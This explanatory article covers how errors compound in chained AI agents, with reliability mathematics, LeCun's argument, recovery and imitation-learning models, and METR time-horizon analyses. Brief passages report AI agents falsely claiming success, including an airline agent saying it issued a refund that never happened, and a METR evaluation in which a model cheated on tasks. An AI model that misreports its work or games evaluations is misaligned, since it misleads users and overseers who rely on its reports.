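# How errors compound across chained AI agents, and which designs contain them

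## What does it mean for errors to compound?

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works towards a goal over several steps. It usually has tools that let it search the web, run code or query a database, and it uses the results to choose its next action. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering article by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

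Developers often divide a large job among several agents. Agents that work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as its input, form a chain. Each agent's part of the chain is a stage, which may contain many steps. A handoff is the point where one agent passes its output to the next.

Errors compound in a chain in two ways. Each added stage is another chance to make a mistake, so a longer chain is more likely to contain at least one. An early mistake also becomes part of the material that later agents work from, so those agents can do their own jobs perfectly and still produce something wrong. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* lists "the potential for compounding errors" among the drawbacks of letting agents direct their own work. Errors also compound in the simpler systems the article calls workflows, where a programmer fixes the order of the model calls in advance, because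 these also pass outputs from one call to the next.

### A pipeline that writes a report

A chain of four agents might produce a financial report. The first gathers sources, such as a company's annual filings. The second extracts the figures, the third analyses them, and the fourth writes the text.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline much like this one, with a researcher agent that extracts figures from US company filings, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. Each agent after the researcher received only its predecessor's text, without the source documents or any indication of how certain each figure was.

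In their worked example, the researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold, the direct cost of making what the company sells, as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise from the year before. The writer describes the rise as "significant cost headwinds" and attributes it to supply-chain disruptions. The reviewer, which can check only whether the text is internally consistent, approves it as sound. The trend, its explanation and the approval all rest on one misreported number.

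### The four fates of an error

Once a wrong figure reaches a later stage, that stage can do one of four things with it.

- Pass it on. The writer copies $71.2 billion into the report, and the error leaves the stage the same size as it came in.
- Amplify it, so that it does more damage after the stage than before. Suppose costs in the previous year were $65 billion. The true figure would then mean a fall of about 3%, while the wrong one gives a rise of nearly 10%. A number that was 13% too high has reversed the conclusion.
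- Correct it. The analyst notices that the cost does not fit the revenue and profit in the same notes, and works out the right value.
- Never use it. The report turns out to be about staffing, and the cost figure drops out.

Attenuation is the opposite of amplification. The error survives but matters less, as when an analyst averages one wrong figure with nine right ones. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures these outcomes with an amplification factor for the whole chain. A value below 1 means the chain reduced the errors on balance, a value near 1 means it preserved them, and a value above 1 means it made them worse.

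All four fates seem to occur in practice. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in a version of their pipeline that had no checks and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. In the final reports, 60.7% of the wrong figures survived and 26.6% had been replaced by the right value. The other 13% or so had presumably disappeared from the text.

### New errors and inherited errors

The analyst's 8.3% is an inherited error, a wrong output that comes from wrong input, even though the arithmetic may be correct. The writer's mention of supply chains looks like a new error, because the analyst's job was to supply changes and ratios, not their causes. This distinction helps a developer find what to fix, because a better analyst won't correct a bad extraction. Step accuracy, written *p*, is the chance that a step or stage is done correctly *given correct input*, so the error rate, *e*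 = 1 − *p*, counts only new errors.

Inherited errors are common enough to form their own category. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) tested five models on long data-analysis sessions, 2,225 requests in all, in which later requests depended on earlier results. It sorted the wrong answers by cause, including "cascade errors", in which the agent handles the current request correctly but starts from a wrong earlier result. These were the most common of the three error types linked to session length, which together made up 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model. Each session had a single agent, so an agent can inherit errors from its own earlier work.

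A stage can also introduce a new error by overriding a correct answer it receives. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from two other events at a handoff, in which the receiving agent either adopts a wrong answer or corrects it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes a different kind of displacement, in which an incoming wrong answer pulls the receiving agent towards that answer even when the agent has enough evidence to correct it.

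Reliability engineers distinguished between faults, errors and failures long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, set out the usual definitions in 2004. In the version that the German computing institute HPI (2014) teaches, a fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that can lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the service departs from what it should be. In a large system made of smaller ones, one component's failure is the next component's fault. In the report pipeline, a confusing table might be the fault, the wrong number in the extracting agent's notes the error, and the delivery of that number to the analyst the failure, which is then a fault for the analyst. Writing on AI agents mostly uses "error" for all three.

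### Fatal, recoverable and silent errors

An error is recoverable if a later stage can still bring the task to a correct result, and fatal if none can. Which it is depends at least as much on the information and actions available to later stages as on the mistake itself. Singh and Pawar's reviewer had no filings, so it could not detect a plausible wrong figure that agreed with the rest of the text. The same error would be recoverable if the reviewer had the filing. Actions in the outside world are harder to undo than changes to text, since an agent can rewrite a paragraph but may have no way to get back a payment.

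Recovery also requires a sign that an error has occurred. A visible failure leaves one, such as a crash, an error message or a refusal. Anthropic found that telling an agent when a tool is failing and letting it adapt "works surprisingly well". A silent failure leaves no such sign. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes an agent that asks an online catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. The reply is well formed and has a success code, but the number is wrong. In the paper's tests of such faults, an unprotected agent gave wrong answers 74% of the time.

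Agents also produce silent failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports an airline agent that told a customer it had refunded $686 to a card when the database held no record of a refund. On AppWorld, a set of test tasks in everyday apps, false reports of success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that state when they have finished. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, classes 75% of failures as silent, meaning that only someone reading the output would notice them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of the failures in *MAESTRO* were outputs that were missing or too vague to use, not confident falsehoods. Both suggest that a developer who counts only crashes will miss most failures. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026) found silent failures in astrophysics too, where agents wrote code that ran without trouble but returned believable,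 incorrect results.

A handoff can turn a visible failure into a silent one. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents in one personal-assistant system over eight weeks. In one, a logging bug saved a web error page in a store of text that another model later read. Although the page plainly showed a failure, the model wrote a confident industry analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Every automatic test passed. People discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures in Wu's collection by looking at the output. Wu selected the incidents because they were silent, so they show how such failures happen but not how often.

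### Independent and correlated errors

Two errors are independent if knowing that one has happened gives no clue about whether the other has, as with the tosses of two coins. Agents' errors are often not independent, because the agents may share a model, a source, or a task that is hard for all of them. Errors that occur together more often than independence would predict are correlated.

Singh and Pawar asked several models to find the 346 planted figures without access to the filings. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If the misses were independent, we would expect both models to miss the same figure about 23 times (95 × 84 ÷ 346), but they did so 45 times. DeepSeek caught 50 of the 95 figures that Gemini missed, compared with the 72 expected under independence, so adding it as a second checker helped much less than its overall detection rate would suggest. A likely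 reason is that some planted figures were too plausible for anyone to spot without the source.

The extreme case is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault makes several supposedly independent parts fail at once. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) fed false information into six arrangements of question-answering agents. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when one agent received it, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received it. In the report pipeline, a faulty press summary that three analysts all consult would be such a fault.

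Correlation between agents' errors is harmful when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. But it can help in a plain sequence, where every stage has to be right, because mistakes concentrated in a few hard tasks leave the other tasks free of errors.

### How developers arrange agents

A sequence is only one way to connect agents, and the connections determine which agents a wrong figure can reach.

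| Arrangement | Who receives whose output | In the report example | Where a wrong figure can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Each agent receives the output of the one before | Gather, extract, analyse, write | To every later stage |
| Parallel workers | Workers do not see one another's output; a last step combines it | Three agents each extract figures from a different filing | Into the combined result, unless the last step compares answers |
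| Orchestrator with workers | One agent assigns the work and receives all the results | A lead agent sends out searches and writes up the findings | To the orchestrator, and through it to other workers |
| All-to-all discussion | Every agent reads every other agent's output, often for several rounds | Several analysts debate what the figures mean | To every agent within one round |

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls the last three arrangements independent, centralized and decentralized, and adds a hybrid with an orchestrator and some direct exchange between workers. The paper also has its own task-level measure of "error amplification", which is a team's error rate divided by a single agent's error rate on the same tasks. This ratio can exceed 1 even if no individual error grows as it passes through the system.

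Anthropic distinguishes two ways of running workers in parallel. In sectioning, each worker takes a different piece of the job, and in voting, several workers attempt the same piece. Voting can outvote a wrong answer, but sectioning produces only one attempt at each piece, so the system has no other attempt to compare it with.

Real systems mix these forms. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans the work and workers search in parallel. The lead agent then passes the findings to a separate agent that adds the citations, so the last part is a short sequence. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes other variants, including a shared store that every agent can read and write. A wrong entry in that store can reach any agent that later looks it up.

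Handoffs can also do damage when no agent writes anything false. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* compares teams that split planning, coding, testing and review among separate agents to a "telephone game", in which each handoff loses some detail. For example, an agent that tests a program may not know why the programming agent built it as it did.

### The ten-stage pipeline

Suppose the report pipeline now has ten stages: plan the questions, search, select sources, extract figures, convert them to common units, calculate changes, interpret them, draft, edit, and add citations. Suppose also that each stage is right 95% of the time when its input is correct, so *p* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.05. The 95% is illustrative, not measured. We want to calculate task success, the chance that the finished report is correct.

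The example assumes that every stage is equally accurate, that each output is either right or wrong, that stages make new errors independently, that the finished report needs all ten outputs to be right, and that no stage corrects errors it inherits. Real chains break all of these assumptions to some degree. Under them, task success is the product of the ten stage accuracies. A stage that repairs some inherited errors raises task success above that product, while a stage that grows less accurate as the work goes on lowers task success.

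## How fast should success fall as steps are added?

### The product rule

The first stage of the report pipeline gets its part right 95% of the time. So does the second when its input is correct, which means that both are right 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, or about 90%. The third stage keeps 95% of those cases, which leaves 86%. Each further stage multiplies the result by 0.95 again, so for *n* stages of equal accuracy

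task success = *p*ⁿ

If each of ten stages independently has a 5% chance of introducing an error, the chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. About four reports in ten will therefore be wrong.

Adding ten 5% error rates gives a failure rate of 50%, which is too high because it counts a report with two errors twice. Adding works well when the total is small. For example, a chain of ten stages, each with an error rate of 0.1%, fails almost exactly 1% of the time.

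When stages differ in accuracy, we multiply their accuracies, so a chain is less reliable than its weakest stage. If one of ten 95% stages fell to 80%, task success would drop from about 60% to about 50%. Making one stage perfect instead would raise task success only to 63%. For the whole pipeline to succeed 95% of the time, each stage would need to be about 99.5% accurate.

Reliability engineers call a machine that needs every one of its parts a series system, and they call the product rule Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) traces the law to the V-1 flying bomb of the Second World War. It reports that the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launch pad or came down in the English Channel, even though the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Lusser's law explained how a machine with very many good parts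 could still be unreliable. Høyland and Rausand describe Lusser as a mathematician brought in as a consultant, but EBSCO's *German V-1 and V-2 Weapons Are Deployed* names him as the aircraft's designer, so parts of the story may be inaccurate.

### How long can a chain be?

The rule also works backwards. If we choose the success rate *s* that we need, we can calculate how many steps the chain can have. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

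*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this number of steps the horizon length. This length rises steeply as step accuracy approaches 100%.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 69 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

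Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts the error rate by a factor of ten, which lengthens the 50% horizon from about 69 steps to about 693. The 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, since even shrinking gains per step can rapidly increase the length of task that a model completes.

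The same arithmetic limits high reliability to much shorter tasks. An agent with 99% step accuracy has an even chance of completing 69 steps, but it is 99% reliable for only one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, works with time instead of steps and assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, never changes. Under this assumption, every agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Whether real agents have a constant hazard rate is an empirical question.

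### LeCun's argument that long texts must fail

The best-known use of the product rule in AI is Yann LeCun's argument against language models themselves. LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defined *e* as the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls exponentially towards zero as *n* grows. He called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

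Even a small error rate per token makes an error likely in a long text. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the example of a 1% error rate, at which a 200-token text has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. At 0.1%, half of all texts would contain an error after roughly 700 tokens, or about a page.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same for every token, errors are independent, and a text that has gone wrong never recovers. LeCun acknowledges the independence assumption in his seminar slides, which include the words "assuming independence of errors" (LeCun, 2025), and he calls it "a very strong assumption" in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

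### Is the error rate constant?

Tokens are not equally risky. In a sentence that gives Boeing's costs as $63.1 billion, a model is much more likely to get the digits wrong than the word "billion". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore use two error rates, a high one for a few key tokens and a low one for the rest, which falls towards zero as the text supplies more context. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, the chance of a correct text is roughly

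(1 − *e*_key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They cite measurements that put key tokens at between 5% and 10% of a text.

If errors occur only at key tokens, but these remain a fixed share of the text, success falls more slowly but still exponentially. Suppose the error rate is 1% for key tokens and zero for all others. If 9% of tokens are key, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct 40% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 0.01% of the time. The paper's bolder idea is that the number of key tokens, *k*, grows more slowly than the text. If *k* were the square root of the length, the text of 10,000 tokens would have 100 key tokens and be correct 37% of the time. If *k* stopped growing, extra length would not reduce the chance of a correct text any further.

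Arbuzov and colleagues present this slower growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and both error rates together. If key tokens made up a stable share of the output, *k* would grow in proportion to length, which would count against the hypothesis. The reply also seems weaker for a chain of agents than for a string of tokens, because extracting the figures and interpreting them are both key decisions, and few of the pipeline's ten stages could go wrong without harm.

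### Are the errors independent?

Success falls more slowly when errors are concentrated in hard tasks. Suppose half of all reports are easy, with 99% accuracy at each stage, and half are hard, with 91%. Average stage accuracy is still 95%, but ten-stage success is 65% instead of 60%. The gap is wider at fifty stages, where success is 31% with the mixture and 8% without it, and nearly all the correct reports are easy ones. Ord points out more generally that a mixture of exponential curves falls more slowly than a single exponential.

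In the podcast, Fridman suggested another reason why errors might not simply accumulate: training data is mostly true, so it might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining prompts are far too numerous to cover. His reply is a good reason to expect more mistakes on unusual requests, but it doesn't show that each token carries an equal and independent risk of error.

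### Can a text recover?

A model can correct itself by writing that its last figure was wrong and then giving the right one, and Arbuzov and colleagues describe such corrections as routine. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the assumption of no recovery, arguing that a model cannot itself roll back an early error, but this is true only of the tokens, which remain in the text.

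LeCun's slides show all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. By definition, a text that has left the smaller tree can never return, so a text with a mistake that the next sentence could correct has not left it. The *e* in the formula must therefore be the rate of *unrecoverable* errors, which could be far lower than the rate of ordinary mistakes. The argument includes no estimate of *e*.

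A participant in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected on similar grounds that a long text needs to make sense, not match one particular sequence. That objection is strongest against formal versions of the argument, such as Bachmann and Nagarajan's, which assume a single correct response. LeCun's version allows many correct answers, but the more there are, the smaller *e* is likely to be.

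Recovery can also come from outside the model. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest a program that checks for errors and backtracks when it finds one. They argue that compounding shows only that a model may fail to carry out a plan, not whether it has learned a good one. They also found a failure that this program could not fix. They trained models to find a route from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. During training, a model sees the correct route so far, so it can get each later point by looking up the next link. It never learns the one hard choice, which branch to take at the start. Nearly all the risk is in that step, so the number of steps is a poor guide to the chance of success here.

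LeCun is right that a system would decay as he describes if its errors were independent, unrecoverable and occurred at a fixed rate. But he has not shown that language models meet these conditions, so the claim that they *must* drift into error does not follow.

### What if later stages repair errors?

Recovery changes the shape of the curve as well as its speed. Suppose that the work in a chain is either correct or broken. At each stage, correct work breaks with probability 0.05, and the stage repairs broken work with probability 0.20. If *x* is the chance that the work is correct before a stage, the chance afterwards is

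0.95*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*) = 0.20 + 0.75*x*

This leaves *x* unchanged when *x* is 0.80. Of 100 reports, 80 are then correct and 20 broken. The next stage breaks 5% of the 80 and repairs 20% of the 20, which is four reports in each direction. If the work starts correct, its chance of being correct after *n* stages is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75ⁿ. That is 81% after ten stages, and it settles at 80% instead of falling to zero.

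With a break rate *b* and a repair rate *r*, the long-run level is *r*/(*r* + *b*), so it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. At a break rate of 5%, the chain would settle at 50% if the repair rate were also 5%, and at 17% if it were 1%. Reaching 95% through repair alone would take a repair rate of 95%, but cutting the break rate from 5% to 1% would achieve the same level with repair still at 20%.

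The 20% is illustrative and probably too high for a chain without checks. In Singh and Pawar's unchecked pipeline, the later stages together replaced only 26.6% of the planted wrong figures with the right value.

Some errors cannot be repaired, such as a payment to the wrong account. The last column below assumes that one break in ten is permanent.

| Stages | No repair | 20% repair | 20% repair, one break in ten permanent |
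|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% | 79% |
| 20 | 36% | 80% | 75% |
| 50 | 8% | 80% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 80% | 54% |

Exponential decay returns in the last column, but much more slowly, at about 0.4% per stage. Most failures in short chains come from ordinary, repairable mistakes, while in very long chains the rare permanent errors determine whether the chain succeeds. To that extent, LeCun's argument still holds.

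The repair model gives the chance that the work is correct after *n* steps, but the chance that it was never wrong is still *p*ⁿ. A reader of the finished report cares only about the final state, but if each stage publishes its results or trades on them, earlier errors matter even after a later stage corrects them.

### What if a mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar?

A mistake often makes further mistakes more likely, because it puts the agent in a situation that it has not learned to handle. The discussion so far has left out this effect. Researchers in robotics studied it in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. For example, a program that learns to steer from a good driver's laps sees mostly the middle of the track, so it has few examples of what to do when a small steering error takes it to the edge.

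Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let ε be the program's error rate in the situations that the *expert* meets, and let *T* be the number of steps. If mistakes did no further harm, we would expect *T*ε of them. In the worst case, though, the first mistake spoils every step that follows. It can happen at any of *T* steps, with a chance of at most ε at each, and it can spoil up to *T* steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

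*T* × ε × *T* = *T*²ε

When one error leads to others, doubling the length of the task can quadruple the number of mistakes. In the ten-stage pipeline, an average of 0.5 stages per report would be wrong if each error affected only its own stage, and 2.4 if every stage after the first error were also wrong.

This bound limits the number or cost of mistakes, not the chance of a flawless run, which is the same in both cases. It stops being informative once *T* exceeds 1/ε, because *T*²ε is then larger than the total number of steps.

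Real examples can come close to quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem that Matti Kääriäinen described in 2006. A predictor that errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous output would make one mistake in 100 steps. When it has to use its own previous output, the example's formula gives about 29 mistakes. The formula matches a repair model in which the break rate and repair rate are both 1%, so half of the outputs are wrong in the long run.

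### Training on recovery

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the program learns to copy those choices.
2. The program attempts the task itself and records the situations it reaches, including those its own mistakes create.
3. The expert supplies the right action for each of these situations.
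4. The program trains again on all the examples so far, and the cycle repeats from the second step.

The guarantee for this method replaces *T*²ε with roughly *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the program meets. The factor *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately. It is small when the expert could get back on course within a few steps, and the penalty then grows only in proportion to length. If even the expert could not recover, *u* can be as large as *T*, which removes the advantage over the earlier guarantee.

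Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space. Training an ordinary imitator on more laps of expert driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The program trained with DAgger encountered those situations in training and learned to get out of them. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where each guess could affect the next only through a single letter. DAgger raised character accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

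Later work showed that errors in ordinary imitation need not grow as fast as the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed how performance depends on the number of expert demonstrations rather than assuming a fixed error rate per step. They assumed that the program could match the expert exactly. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the program uses one set of parameters for every step, training with a common objective called logarithmic loss makes the program's total shortfall against the expert grow only in proportion to task length. With separate parameters for each step, quadratic growth can return. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the normalised gap between program and expert.

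These results are about training a single program, so they apply to chains of language models only by analogy. Developers should probably train and test each stage on the flawed outputs that earlier stages actually produce, as well as on clean inputs.

### What to measure

One overall success rate cannot show which model applies. A ten-stage chain that succeeds 60% of the time may have stages that are 95% accurate and repair no errors, or stages that are 86% accurate and repair 20% of the errors they receive. At twenty stages, the first chain would succeed 36% of the time and the second 59%.

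To separate the two rates, a developer can give each stage correct input and count the new errors, then plant known errors and count how many the stage repairs. It helps to test both early and late in the chain, because accuracy may change as the work goes on. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the share of steps that update the previous state correctly, whether or not that state was right. This definition mixes clean and flawed histories, so the developer should also report accuracy separately for each. Lower accuracy after flawed histories would suggest that one mistake makes the next more likely.

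The developer also needs success rates at several lengths. Plotted with a logarithmic scale for success, a constant rate of fatal errors gives a straight line, while repair makes the line flatten. Miranda proposes fitting both models to such data, with and without a program that checks the output. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) uses linear growth in the number of mistakes as the baseline for no accumulation and quadratic growth as the worst case.

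The line can flatten because stages are repairing errors or because some tasks are easier than others. The intermediate results can distinguish these explanations. If stages are repairing errors, some runs will be wrong halfway through and right at the end, whereas if the tasks only differ in difficulty, the successful runs will have been right throughout.

High step accuracy takes a lot of data to establish. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test steps without a mistake, so a perfect score on 300 steps is weak evidence of anything better than 99%. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 error-free steps.

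## Do real agents fail at a constant rate?

The best-known measurements of how agents' success falls with task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Different analysts have concluded from METR's data that an agent's hazard rate is constant, that it falls as a task goes on, and that it may rise.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled professionals to attempt it. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each agent attempts every task in six independent runs. METR then fits a curve to the results:

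success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In March 2025 the best model in METR's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling every seven months. METR's newest results, from November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

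Horizons this long are uncertain because few people have done the tasks. Before the update, 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were eight hours or longer. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that human times in the new collection are also mostly estimates.

Scoring rules can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it measured a horizon of 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). R&D World reported that discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of these figures robust.

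The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the times people take to complete tasks, as large as the variation between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

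### Ord's half-life

In 2025 Ord proposed that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's curves. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% horizon. He explained this by treating a long task as a series of subtasks that must all succeed, which is the product rule with minutes of human work in place of stages. He judged that an exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. He had not tested the fit formally and called for someone to do so.

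If agents failed at a constant rate, their 50% horizon would be about three times their 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15, a ratio of about 4, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5.

These gaps are weaker evidence against a constant hazard than they look. METR's curve has only two parameters, so its 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that improving on much harder tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon. Errors in the human completion times probably widen the gap too, because they tend to lower 80% horizons and raise the 50% horizons of the most capable models, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions.

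Ord also noticed that human success fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would have them completing about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better than agents at going back to fix a failed subtask. But the human curve also combined people of different ability, which alone would slow the decline.

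### The case for a falling hazard

A Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out, allows the hazard to change:

success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

The scale *s* stretches the curve, and the shape κ determines whether the hazard falls (κ < 1), stays constant (κ = 1) or rises (κ > 1). Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Fergus Hamilton fitted such curves in January 2026 and found a κ of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

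If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant hazard means it would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. It would complete between 27% and 35% with Hamilton's shapes for the best models, and 41% with the human shape. With the same model shapes, the 50% horizon would be 3.5 to 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon. The ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 both fall within that range.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents probably have no half-life and that their hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that gets through the early part of a task fails at a lower rate in the rest of it, and long chains fail less often than the product rule suggests.

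### How easy and hard tasks imitate a falling hazard

Zhao objects that METR's curve compares different tasks of different lengths, rather than following one task from beginning to end. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can flatten this curve even though no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, as in the earlier example of easy and hard reports.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure in each hour of human work, and half are hard, with a constant 60% chance.

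| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 3% | 34% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.1% | 22% | 10% |

The apparent hazard falls from 35% to 10% because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. In this example, the 50% horizon is 1 hour 53 minutes and the 80% horizon is 28 minutes. Their ratio is 4, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, even though every task has a constant hazard.

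Demographers have long known about this effect. Zhao showed that a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce any curve of METR's form in which β is at most 1, or equivalently, in which the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon. Tasks with rising hazards can also produce such a curve if they differ enough in difficulty. A Weibull fit with κ below 1 is therefore compatible with falling, constant or rising hazards within each task. In one of Zhao's simulations, the fitted shape was 0.53 even though every task had a constant hazard.

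Steeper curves, with β above 1, are more informative because a mixture of constant hazards cannot produce them. In Zhao's model, they require a rising hazard. When Zhao refitted METR's older data, β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models. GPT-5's β was 1.11, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.5 between the two horizons instead of 5.5, so even the size of the gap depends on how the analyst fits the curve.

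### What repeated runs add

Suppose an agent completes half of all two-hour tasks. It might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might always complete one half of the tasks and always fail the other half. Running each task once gives a 50% success rate in either case. Running each task twice distinguishes the two cases, because both runs would succeed on 25% of the tasks in the first case and on 50% in the second.

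Real agents fail consistently on some tasks and only some of the time on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measured this consistency more widely, by running 15 agents repeatedly on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that often require web browsing. If an agent succeeds on a share *p̂* of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p̂* − 1)². The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed.

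The agents' average consistency scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. At 0.87, two runs of the same task end differently about 6% of the time, and at 0.55, about 22% of the time. The least consistent agent completed 50.3% of its tasks. If each task had been a coin toss, its score would have been much closer to zero, so most of its failures depended on the task. A consistent agent isn't necessarily accurate. The least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80, presumably because it failed the same ones every time.

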